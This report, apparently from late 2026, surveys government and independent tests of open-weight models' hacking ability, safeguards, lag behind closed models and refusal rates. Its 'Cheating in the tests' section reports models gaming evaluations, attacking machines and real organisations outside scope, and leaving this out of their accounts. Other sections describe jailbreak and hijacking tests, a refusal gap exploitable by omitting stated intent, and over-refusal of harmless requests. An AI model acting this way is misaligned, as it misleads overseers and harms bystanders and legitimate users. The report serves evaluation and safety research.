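ExploitBench examines in more depth how models turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit, a difficult stage of an attack. The most serious outcome it grades is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any instructions.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many such skills. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and tries to advance through it to remove the company's data. It may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and testers record the furthest step it reaches.

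The steps are checkpoints, and later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explained in its account of the range. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done well under half of the work. The step number also doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI points out that a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have the skill but lose track of a long plan.

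To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI plots ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve the task about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a model that navigates networks well but is poor at exploiting browser flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a model.

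### GLM-5.2's mixed results

On CAISI's two main hacking tests, GLM-5.2 scored below the closed models tested alongside it. It earned 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 39.3%, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. CAISI still judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

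CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published science and mathematics scores to check that neither the compression nor a configuration mistake had weakened the model.

The safeguard and security results were less uniform:

| CAISI's test | What GLM-5.2 did |
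|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 ExploitBench tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks that a program kept improving | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as American closed ones |

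The first two results are consistent because the requests were worded differently. The 30 requests include a criminal purpose, while an ExploitBench task is only a request for a working exploit. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests more for stated bad intentions than for dangerous work, so anyone who leaves out the intention gets help. Refusing to write any exploits would also block defenders.

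Hijacking, or taking control of a model through prompt injection, harms the person using the model. That person has no reason to remove its protections, so GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is more useful in practice than its refusals. But the adaptive attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

CAISI tested the American models in this part with all their public safeguards, including separate filters, and tested GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running it privately would use it. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but it doesn't show that the American models themselves had better refusal training, since the filters may have done much of the blocking.

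CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing refusals might have changed little for hacking, because the model already attempted every exploit task, but it could have mattered a good deal for biology.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July.

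On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Of the 16 flags available for each flaw, K3 earned about five, GLM-5.2 about four and the American models about twelve. Five flags are enough to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw, but K3's average may combine better and worse attempts. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. If the 41 flaws are a random sample of similar ones, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% (1 − 0.025^(1/41) ≈ 0.086), so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

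In its own report, dated two weeks earlier, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The agencies do not explain the three-point rise since then. Small changes to the testing software could account for it, and a shift of that size would not erase K3's lead of almost eight points. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the agencies did not name the top American models, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the comparison.

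On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which raised its average. The other nine attempts averaged roughly 15 steps ((170 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15.3), so a typical run ended just short of halfway, before most of the harder work.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. This shows that K3 will do offensive work on request, but it might still refuse some openly malicious requests. The agencies did not report giving it any like the 30 that CAISI gave GLM-5.2.

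The Decoder suggests that K3 may have been weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach K3 programming but little hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 this way, but the accusation is disputed. The explanation would fit the scores, but it remains a guess. Taking over a browser is also among the hardest tasks in these tests, so a somewhat weaker model would fail there first however it was trained.

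The security company Irregular reached a similar overall conclusion by different means. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but that it solved nothing in the hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular ran K3 on its own machines, so the agencies' result probably wasn't specific to Moonshot's service. Irregular thought the remaining gap was more in reliability over long tasks than in security knowledge. Poor reliability over long tasks had also held back gpt-oss a year earlier.

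### One success in ten

Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If attempts are independent and nothing in the network reacts to them, ten more attempts would produce at least one success about 3% of the time at the low end of that range and more than 99% of the time at the high end.

A model can also have the ability and still fail every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so a developer or government that treated ten failures as proof of safety would wrongly clear it about that often. Thirty attempts would reduce this to about 4%, at three times the cost. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at Z.ai's prices, so money is not a serious obstacle to running more.

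The comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimate of K3's own success rate. The two best closed models completed The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one completion for K3. If K3 were as good as the model it was being compared with, a gap as large as one against seven would occur about 2% of the time, and a gap as large as one against six about 6% of the time. The difference between K3's one completion and GLM-5.2's none could easily be chance. The average step is more informative for comparing those two models because it includes every attempt, even unfinished ones.

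One success is enough to show that K3 can attack a weak network without human help. How often it would succeed is uncertain, but an attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly protected companies may not need a high success rate.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the harder ranges

UK AISI built harder ranges during 2026. On 8 December, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

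*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the two models on three tests. Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. K3.1 Pro completed its 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro completed it once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route in, and neither model completed it in 12 attempts each.

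These numbers are too small to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%, and two in ten with a rate between 3% and 56%. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

Zero Energy separates K3.1 Pro from the best closed models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, but the difference between twelve successes and none is still very large.

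K3.1 Pro's result is awkward for Moonshot, which had cut hacking data from the model's training text and practice environments. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). K3.1 Pro meets that aim because closed models remain ahead, but the aim also allows Moonshot to publish the most dangerous open-weight model yet, as long as a closed model is more dangerous.

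AISI's test can't show whether the data cuts worked. Success on the new ranges depends mainly on persistence and planning, which Moonshot was trying to improve. AISI did not test exploit development, where the effects of the missing data would be most likely to show. It also did not report K3's performance on the same ranges.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, without a jailbreak, and the model refused none of the tasks. AISI ran the same tests on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, though the public version has them on.

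### How the ranges differ from real attacks

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it initial access and told it to do so. The Last Ones, a test environment, has a route planted by its designers, no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker must first get in, may find no route at all and may lose access after one mistake.

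Doing Life Advanced removes the free start, and the newer ranges add antivirus software and up-to-date machines. The ranges still lack human defenders and the cloud services that many companies rely on. A model that completes them might fail quickly against a bank with a round-the-clock security team. The results apply better to a small firm or local council with little security monitoring.

Other features of the tests probably make the models look weaker than they are. The institutes cap the tokens in each attempt, and AISI has found that raising such caps changes the capability it measures. CAISI ran its agent tests with a standard harness. Neither institute reports fine-tuning any of these models for hacking, although OpenAI did this to gpt-oss and most researchers now recommend it for open-weight models. The government tests therefore measure what the published models can do for an attacker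 who makes little effort to improve them.

The artificial networks inflate the scores, and the limited elicitation lowers them. Nobody knows how large either effect is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A better-equipped attacker might do considerably better than K3 did in the range and still fail against a competent defender.

### Cheating in the tests

A model can also complete a task without having the skill the task is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined for cheating in AISI's hacking tests had tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had not prompted any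 of them to cheat, and it doesn't assume they intended to deceive.

AISI found these cheating attempts by using another AI model to flag suspicious actions in each run. That model misses some attempts, so the reported rates are minimums. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI infers that a developer's training methods have a large influence on them.

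Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating. They often failed to mention it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also frequently left it out. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

The five models in the analysis all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has not published cheating rates for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and the reported rates can't be assumed to apply to them. Undetected cheating matters most for results like K3's on The Last Ones, where K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and a single cheat would leave it with no successes. However, AISI says that staff review the transcripts of all its published capability tests by hand and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected a reported result. One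 completed run is easy to read carefully, so K3's success is probably genuine.

Later that month, models in an AISI hacking test directed the same kind of behaviour at real people and organisations. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the attacks succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

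Faisal reports that AISI disconnected the test machines from the internet when it tested K3.1 Pro. This protects bystanders and stops a model from looking up solutions. It also removes a tool that any real attacker would have, so the test may underestimate the model's abilities a little more than one with internet access would.

### Testing after release

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. It probably came out later than that, because it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, a month after the release. CAISI published its K2 Thinking results 36 days after that model's release, and AISI published its report on K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out.

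The K3 assessment came four days before the planned release, so Moonshot could in principle have delayed the weights or added safeguards. It went ahead, and there is no public evidence that the results affected its decision. Testing before the release was less thorough because the agencies could not yet host the model themselves. AISI planned to run K3 through its usual short tasks and ranges once the weights were out, but it does not appear to have published the results.

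Network owners can still learn from a test done after release what capabilities attackers now have, and AISI used its K3.1 Pro results to repeat official advice on basic security. If the test comes a month late, defenders lose a month of preparation. Government testing can't serve as a check on the release unless the developer gives the government access beforehand.

### Biology and child safety

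No government appears to have published a test of how much a named open-weight language model could help someone make a biological weapon. The closest is a safeguard evaluation in which CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that explains a procedure that would never work therefore scores as badly as one that gives expert help.

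In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight biology models, which work with proteins rather than ordinary language. It found that leaving hazardous data out of training was effective and selective, though the effect might not survive fine-tuning, which roughly matches the Deep Ignorance results for language models. AISI also tested leading models for chemical and biological abilities in 2024, but its list of publications includes no such results for GLM-5.2 or the Kimi models.

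The institutes may have run biological tests and kept them private. Detailed results could show a would-be attacker which model to download and which parts of the work it handles well. But a government could publish an overall rating without the questions or scores, as developers do when they say a model is below their threshold. Without such a rating, outsiders can't tell whether a model was tested or whether the results were worrying.

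AISI described its approach to AI-generated CSAM in December 2025, including its work with other parts of government and outside experts, but neither institute appears to have published child-safety test results for any open-weight language model.

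## Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models have so far reached each new level of ability some months after the best closed models. A bank or software company with access to the strongest closed models can use that time to fix flaws in its systems before criminals can download a model of similar ability whose safeguards can't be enforced. AISI therefore describes the lag as "preparation time".

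Anthropic tried to use the lag to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex software attacks by itself, but gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived by September. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so the head start lasted less than five months. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile.

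*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, takes a less hopeful view. Restricting one closed model can't keep such abilities from criminals for good, but a delay of a few months is still valuable to organisations that can install fixes quickly.

### How to calculate a lag

An open model's lag is the time between the release of its weights and the release of the first closed model that did at least as well on the same tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the overall lag is 187 days, or about six months. On hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026, so the lag is 131 days, or a little over four months.

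The estimated lag depends on how close a match has to be. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* treats DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as having matched GPT-4o, although its combined score was slightly lower (94.1 against 95.5). GPT-4o came out in May 2024, which gives a lag of about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, pairs DeepSeek V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus, and gets 9.8 months.

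A small error in a score can also change the lag by months, because closed models come out at irregular intervals. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so the lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release and is about five months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the lag would have been measured from GPT-5's release and would have been more than eight months. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, but a two-point error is still well within what is plausible.

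Estimates also depend on the date researchers stop counting. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag at release is a better measure of how long defenders had to prepare, since attackers can download the weights from that day.

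### Differences of date, subject and model

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of general ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's cybersecurity index. The table compares these results with the other main estimates from 2026.

| Source | Subject | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
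| CAISI, May | Five fields, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General ability | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Four fields, including hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
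| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

The estimates for hacking are closer than they seem. Barry's estimate of six to seven months counts back from October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became public. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, about 127 days before GLM-5.3. That lag of roughly four months is similar to the one CAISI found for GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

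A model can trail the frontier by different amounts in different subjects. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be further behind in hacking. Kimi was about two months behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out, but its results on AISI's cyber ranges matched those of a closed model from June, four to five months earlier. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. None of the estimates in the table measures help with making biological weapons, so defenders against that threat can't assume that open models trail by four or eight months there.

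The estimated lag also depends on which open model is used. Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December, but it trailed closed models by almost three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A company that wants an American model may care about Ergo's lag, but an attacker can download whichever model is best. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons gave similar results in mid-2026 because the strongest Chinese models had public weights, but the results would differ if a Chinese developer kept its best model closed.

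### The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails closed models range from about two months to eight. All of them cover the same model and count from its release, so differences in model or date cannot explain the spread.

| Evidence | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results that DeepSeek published | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
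| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's cyber range | None given; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's combined score | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which did worse on the ranges than a closed model seven months older. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it used fewer of them.

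CAISI calculated its combined score with item response theory, as it later did for GLM-5.2. This method estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model, which avoids two problems that would make a plain average of benchmark scores misleading. Five extra points on an easy test mean less than five on a hard one, and older models have no scores on some newer tests.

CAISI applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14 (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the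 time.

That large gap comes mainly from a few tests. CAISI lists results for V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, and on six of them it was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. It did much worse on the other three:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
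| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

### Criticism of the private tests

Brand and Lambert (2026) discussed the controversial V4 Pro evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. One objection is that outsiders cannot check private tests. A sceptic might add that American models did best on tests that only the American government can run.

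That description fits only PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, supplied the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI's July report describes the hacking challenges as a public benchmark. But CAISI ran only some of those challenges on V4 Pro and used its statistical model to estimate the results for the rest. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. This partly answers the suspicion of bias, although readers have to take its word for it. CAISI does not appear to have published a direct reply to its critics.

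Private tests reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The company placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

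Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the test questions, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that faulty hosting may lower the scores. CAISI instead ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published science scores. However, a short science question might not reveal a fault that appears only during a long programming task.

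Results from private tests still deserve more weight in a safety assessment, because attackers want a model that works on unfamiliar systems, not on published exercises. V4 Pro's lag therefore looks longer than two months, but the eight-month estimate is imprecise because another reasonable mix of tests could give a different answer.

CAISI's July report dropped the abstract reasoning tests, which had counted for a fifth of the May result. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven non-hacking benchmarks in the July report, yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5. GLM-5.2's better hacking results probably explain part of this, but dropping abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, may also have contributed. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that Chinese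 developers were catching up.

### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 Pro with that of an American model of similar ability. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

An obvious objection to CAISI's comparison is that it excluded the expensive American models. AISI got a very different result when it compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, V4 Pro's closest match on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

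CAISI's method is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate American alternative, and GPT-5.4 mini's combined score of 749 was close to V4 Pro's 800. AISI's figures are more useful for judging misuse. They suggest that within five months a given level of hacking skill became downloadable and far cheaper, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

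Researchers disagree about the trend as well as the size of the lag. Brand and Lambert summarise CAISI's finding as a widening gap. Edwards and Emberson found that the average lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank, from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the two it tested in 2026.

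None of these changes is large enough to establish a trend. Epoch AI's average lag rose by one month, but a two-point difference on its index can change a single model's lag by more than three months. AISI's two ranges overlap, and its 2025 results come from internal tests that it has not published in detail.

The token limit set for each test adds more uncertainty. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed by 5.7 months on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It measured models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human, a figure that has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual pace, that improvement would take about ten months (log₂(10.5/3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10).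 Giving one model a much higher token limit than another could therefore change the estimate by more than the 5.7-month lag.

Forecasts of when the lag will disappear are riskier still. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to study how quickly open models were catching up. On that date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind, using a different index from the same company because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 when Moonshot launched it as a service in October, above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58.

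Even if the lag stays stable, open models could gain ability in jumps too large for defenders to manage. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, and warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat them. According to Mantell and Stewart, the leading closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index by October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. An open model that closed that gap in one step would give attackers a much larger improvement than one would expect from GLM-5.3's small lead over GPT-5.4.

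### Unreleased closed models

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lag between the first model with an ability and the first downloadable model with it is therefore longer than the published estimates. For example, Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Counting from December would add almost four months to any lag measured against o3, although the model OpenAI announced may have differed somewhat from the one it released.

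Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, but their publicly known release delays have been shorter. Security partners had access to GLM-5.3 up to two weeks before its release, and comparisons with closed models leave out that time.

A longer true lag does not automatically give defenders more time. The companies that received Mythos Preview in April could start looking for flaws immediately, while other organisations had to wait for a comparable public model or for fixes from the programme. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, outside defenders benefit from the extra months only if the company uses the model to find flaws and reports them.

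## Refusal tests by outside organisations

Outside organisations compare how often models refuse harmful requests, as well as what the models can do. In tests published in the second half of 2026, some open-weight models helped with harmful requests far more often than the best closed models. But the rates varied widely within both groups, and the same model could do well in one test and badly in another.

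### How a refusal test works

Testers collect a set of requests and write a rule for what counts as a violation. People or another AI model then apply the rule to each answer, and the testers report the share of answers that were judged violations.

Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at Berkeley, published a refusal test on 3 December 2026. It chose 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). The requests involved hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents on isolated machines without internet access, and other AI models judged whether the agents had actually helped.

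The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%.

A per-run rate doesn't measure how often a model complies when someone repeats a request. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests. If the tries had been independent, the figure would have been about 95% (1 − 0.558^5 ≈ 0.95), so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others. Across all 15 models, the average compliance rate rose from about 15% per run to 28.8% when counting requests that succeeded at least once in five tries.

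Testing agents also requires judging both their actions and their words. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool once before finally refusing. That action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but the final message alone would not show whether it was. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for models that began with text. A model that is about to refuse will naturally start with text, so this difference doesn't show that making models write first would make them safer.

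*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes a benchmark that rates answers to hacking requests on a scale from flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. The scale shows whether a model gives a general explanation or supplies a finished tool, a difference that a single violation rate based on yes-or-no judgements can hide.

Researchers have tried to make the tests more uniform. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. It cited a finding that, by March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. The 2026 tests still use different requests and rules, so their rates can't be compared directly.

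### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Testers therefore also include harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones, and count refusals of these as failures. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the attack on its systems because of such a refusal.

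Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people, because legitimate users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose attackers ask 1% of 100,000 security questions, and a model refuses 99% of their questions and 10% of those from legitimate users. It would refuse 990 questions from attackers and 9,900 from legitimate users. That may still be worthwhile if one successful attack does enough damage, but a test that reported only the 99% would leave out most of the people affected.

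The harm done by an overcautious model differs by subject. It is small for the most dangerous details about biological weapons, because few people have a good reason to ask for them. In security, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and chemistry has a similar overlap. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that the data company Scale AI developed with input from US government experts. It tests whether models help in chemistry scenarios where the same answer could serve either legitimate research or someone planning harm.

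### Scale's hacking prompts

Scale's main result on hacking comes from a test it ran in September 2026 and published in November (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt allowed only one answer. An AI judge recorded a violation if an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

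The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the 1,849 prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Chance can't explain the difference, because the margin of error on the 44% is only about two percentage points (1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,849) ≈ 0.023).

Scale's result comes from the model with the highest violation rate of the six, so it doesn't describe open-weight models in general. Scale could have found a much smaller gap with a different open model, because in Arena's test the most permissive open model complied about twelve times as often as the strictest.

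Scale also describes a more detailed scoring method that gives each conversation two scores. Graders first score the user's request before seeing the model's response, because the response can make the request look more or less malicious than it was. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write a program and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target.

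The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working scanner for security holes is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. If the user names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. Scale also writes versions of the same topic with different levels of risk and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This can catch a model that reacts to alarming words rather than to what the user wants to do.

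Unlike this method, the 44% figure counts every violation equally, so it doesn't show how many were critical. Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing models as coding agents and having security experts judge whether the resulting program is dangerous. The 1,849-prompt test included neither step, so a specific but faulty answer could count as a violation without being of much use to an attacker.

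### A combined index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold when users try common ways of getting round them. It includes only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the grading less disputable, but the index therefore covers few of the difficult cases in which a model has to work out a user's purpose.

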